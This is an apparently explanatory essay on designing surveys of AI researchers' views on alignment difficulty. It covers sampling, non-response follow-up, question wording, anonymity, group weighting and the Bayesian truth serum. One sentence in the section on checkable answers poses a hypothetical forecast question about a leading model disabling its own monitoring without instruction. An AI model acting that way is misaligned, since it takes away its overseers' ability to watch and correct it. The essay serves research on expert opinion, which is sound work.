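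AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports a similar error in a parallel survey of about 250 effective altruists. They predicted that their community would rate the promise of work on AI and other existential risks at 4.43 out of 5, but the actual average was 3.84. In *Predict responses to the existential risk from AI survey*, Bensinger invited people to guess the results of his 2021 survey before he published them. One reader made the opposite mistake, expecting specialists to give a median of 6% for the risk from too little safety research, when the actual median was 20%.

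Nobody seems to have asked a broad sample of conference authors to predict their colleagues' views on how hard alignment is, though small polls of specialists continue. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* reports that the research group CaML polled a panel of 15 alignment researchers because people the group had talked to had "very different intuitions" about where the community stands.

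### A forecast of opinion reported as a probability

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the average expert on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel saw "a 23% chance" of rapid AI progress by 2030. But the panelists had estimated what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, say that slow, moderate or rapid progress best described what had happened. They had not estimated the probability of rapid progress itself.

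These two quantities can be very different. Take two imaginary experts:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rapid progress | 10% | 40% |
| Panelists who will choose "rapid" if it happens | 95% | 50% |
| Panelists who will choose "rapid" if it doesn't | 15% | 5% |
| Average share, weighted by probability | 23% | 23% |
| Most likely share | 15% | 5% |

Expert A's weighted average is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 15% = 23%, and B's is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%. They give the same answer even though B considers rapid progress four times as likely. If they instead report the share they consider most likely, A answers 15% and B answers 5%.

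Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, first objected to the scenarios. Even the slow scenario had household robots unloading dishwashers by 2030, and respondents had no option for near-zero progress, which could have pushed answers upward. Connacher Murphy, one of the panel report's authors, replied that "best matching" also covered slower futures and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Murphy agreed that the report should include the words "best matching" when presenting the results.

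Bouchard then pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. By December 2 the institute had corrected the report, partly in response to titotal's arguments. In the new version, the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario.

The original question had the advantage that the institute can count the panelists' votes and reward accurate forecasts, even though people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. A better questionnaire would ask respondents both for their own probability and for how they expect the panel to vote. A reporter could easily make the same mistake with alignment by turning "30% of experts will say that alignment is solved" into "a 30% chance that alignment will be solved".

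### How to build a better study

Existing studies already contain most of the parts of a good survey on alignment difficulty, but no single study combines them:

| Feature | Study that comes closest | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sampling frame for each population | AI Impacts, for conference authors | Frames for specialists and company staff |
| Separate items for the four claims | AI Impacts on importance, relative difficulty and catastrophe; Berg and colleagues on lateness | All four questions put to the same people |
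| Difficulty conditional on advanced AI | Carlsmith's breakdown of his own estimate | The same breakdown from a large sample |
| Randomized wording | AI Impacts, on extinction | Different wordings of the difficulty question |
| Follow-up of non-responders | AI Impacts, using public information and reasons for declining | Their opinions on alignment |
| Anonymity for company staff | Bensinger's 2021 survey | A large sample from each company |
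| Repeated waves | The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | Regular questions on alignment difficulty |
| Dated, checkable answers | The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the panel | Questions closely tied to alignment |

#### Choosing people and following up

The team should define each population before inviting anyone. Conference authors are easy to list, and Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) also sampled authors at top AI conferences. A specialist could be anyone with two alignment papers in the past three years or a paid job in alignment research. Outsiders have no list of company staff, so the team would need the companies' cooperation. Someone who belongs to two populations should answer once and count in both.

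A smaller sample is better if the team can persuade a larger share of it to respond. A 15% response from 20,000 people gives 3,000 answers, but if nothing is known about the people who didn't respond, the true share holding a given view could lie anywhere in a range 85 points wide. A 40% response from 2,000 people gives only 800 answers but narrows that range to 60 points, while sampling error rises only from about 2 points to 3.5. Reaching 40% would take better payment and more personal contact, since even the small 2016 survey of conference authors got only a 22% response.

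The team would then draw 200 of the 1,200 people who did not respond, offer them more money and ask only one or two questions. Suppose 57% of the original respondents call alignment harder, and 120 of the 200 answer the follow-up, with 45% of them agreeing. The combined estimate is:

0.4 × 57% + 0.6 × 45% = 49.8%

This estimate no longer shows a majority. It still assumes that the 80 people who refused twice resemble the 120 who eventually answered, but that is a much weaker assumption than the one behind an ordinary survey, which collects no answers from non-responders.

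#### Writing the questions

Michael and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined and told respondents to use the definition they thought the community should use. That makes sense when the definition is itself in dispute, but "alignment" has such different meanings that the answers would be hard to interpret. A better questionnaire would define both alignment and advanced AI, for example as AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists. It should also state that a failure doesn't count if developers notice and fix it in time. The questions could then be:

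| Claim | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Importance | How important is it to find a reliable way to align advanced AI? |
| Relative difficulty | Is aligning advanced AI harder than building it? |
| Lateness | Suppose advanced AI exists by 2040. How likely is it that developers will have no reliable way to align it when they first build it? |
| Catastrophe | Suppose they build it without one. How likely is it that human extinction or permanent disempowerment will result? |

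Asking researchers to compare alignment with building advanced AI avoids the vague phrase "other problems in AI". The condition in the lateness question keeps doubts about whether advanced AI will arrive from affecting their answers.

If respondents also give the probability that advanced AI exists by 2040, the team can check whether their answers are consistent. Answers of 60%, 50% and 20% imply a 6% chance of catastrophe by this route. If a respondent separately put the chance of the same event at 30%, the team could show her both figures and ask which she would change.

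Survey teams should randomly assign what respondents read first. A third could read Russell's argument, a third the argument with a reply, and a third neither. The differences between the groups would show how much the argument affects the answers. Grace notes that everyone who finished the AI Impacts survey answered two differently worded questions about outcomes similar to extinction. This also lets a team compare the same person's answers to different wordings. Respondents should predict their colleagues' answers as exact percentages, because broad ranges hide small errors.

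#### Protecting company staff

In 2021 Bensinger asked representatives at OpenAI, DeepMind and other organizations to forward his questionnaire. He let respondents leave out their employer, and 17 of the 44 did. This option protects respondents but makes comparisons between companies less reliable.

An outside body could collect the answers and publish nothing about groups of fewer than ten people. Repeating the survey makes anonymity harder, because the team has to link each person's answers over time. Respondents could create a private code and enter it each time, so the team never needs their names.

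For the most sensitive questions, respondents could privately toss a coin, answering "yes" if it lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails. If 70% say yes, about 50 points come from the coin and the other 20 from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 40%. No single "yes" reveals anyone's opinion, but the method adds random error, so the team needs more respondents.

#### Asking again and checking the answers

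In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from its panel's first wave for the first time. The question was about AI's impact on society by 2040. A study of researchers' views on alignment should also survey the same people repeatedly, to separate changes of mind from changes in the sample. It needs some new respondents in each wave, because people drop out and others enter the field.

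A question's answer can be checked only if the question has a deadline and an agreed way to decide what happened. The AI Impacts question about whether users in 2028 will know the true reasons for an AI system's choices has a date but no agreed test. A clearer question would be whether METR will report by the end of 2028 that a leading model disabled its own monitoring without being told to. Answers to such questions would show who understands near-term AI behavior, but a good record on them would not establish who is right about superintelligence.

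### Weighting the groups

The overall result also depends on how the team combines the populations. Suppose 40% of conference authors and 85% of safety specialists agree that a solution to alignment will come too late, and specialists make up 2% of the total. If each person counts equally, the result is:

0.98 × 40% + 0.02 × 85% = 40.9%, or about 41%

If each group counts equally, it is:

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 85% = 62.5%

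A newspaper could report either a minority or a majority from the same answers, depending on how it weights specialists. Counting each researcher equally shows what a randomly chosen researcher thinks. Giving specialists as a group the same weight as everyone else combined is a judgment about expertise. Specialists would need at least 22% of the weight to produce a majority and at least 78% to produce a 75% consensus. Publishing each group's results separately is better, and anyone who also wants a combined figure should choose the weights before seeing the data.

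Weighting is less controversial when it corrects an unbalanced sample of one population. In the NLP survey, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some meaningful sense, including 61% of respondents in the United States and 31% of those in Europe. Reweighting the sample so that US respondents made up 35% of it, as they do of ACL members, would lower the total to about 45%. This correction is only approximate, because ACL members are not quite the survey's target population.

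### The Bayesian truth serum

People may also adjust their answers to suit their colleagues or employer. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a way to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. Respondents give their own opinion and predict how others will answer, and then receive a score for their opinion. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the formula:

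score = log(actual share who gave the answer ÷ geometric mean of the predicted shares)

The geometric mean of *n* predictions is the *n*th root of their product. Suppose 40% of researchers say that aligning advanced AI is harder than building it, while the average prediction was 20%. Using natural logarithms, the scores are:

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder | 40% | 20% | ln(0.40 ÷ 0.20) = 0.69 |
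| Not harder | 60% | 80% | ln(0.60 ÷ 0.80) = −0.29 |

"Harder" gets the higher score because it is more common than people predicted, even though it is the minority answer. Rewarding the most popular answer would encourage people in the minority to hide their opinion.

People have a reason to answer honestly if they treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. A researcher who thinks alignment is harder might guess that 30% of her colleagues agree, and expect those who disagree to guess only 15%. She therefore expects the average prediction to be below 30%, her own best estimate of the true share. That makes "harder" the answer she expects to be surprisingly common, which gives her a reason to choose it. A colleague who disagrees can reason the same way about "not harder".

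Weaver and Prelec tested the method by asking 133 people which names and terms they recognized from a list in which a third of the items were fake. Some participants competed for $25 prizes based on their truth-serum scores, while others could win the same amount at random. Those competing on score claimed to recognize fewer fake items than the others and about as many real ones, even when participants earned an extra ten cents for every item they claimed to know.

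The mathematical proof assumes that respondents start with the same beliefs about the distribution of opinion, update them correctly in light of their own view, and expect others to answer honestly. It also assumes that the sample is large enough that one person hardly affects the result. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that real surveys are unlikely to meet all of these conditions. For example, people with the same opinion should make identical predictions, but in practice their predictions vary considerably. The method also has other equilibria, in which people gain nothing by being honest if others aren't.

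The assumption that respondents share starting beliefs is especially doubtful in AI, where safety specialists and other researchers tend to talk to different people, so a team should at least score each group separately. A single prediction of 0% would make the geometric mean zero and leave the score undefined, so the questionnaire has to disallow that answer. A $25 prize might not motivate someone at a leading AI company.

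The method rewards sincerity rather than accuracy about the world, so a high score for "harder" would not show that alignment is harder. MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* reports that researchers there have applied the method to chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts, where someone can often check the answer later.

Lehmann (2024) reviewed methods of this kind and suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and use. The simplest choice for an alignment survey would be to pay everyone the same amount and publish the predicted share next to the actual one. In the example, researchers would learn that the share of their colleagues who think alignment is harder is twice what they had assumed.
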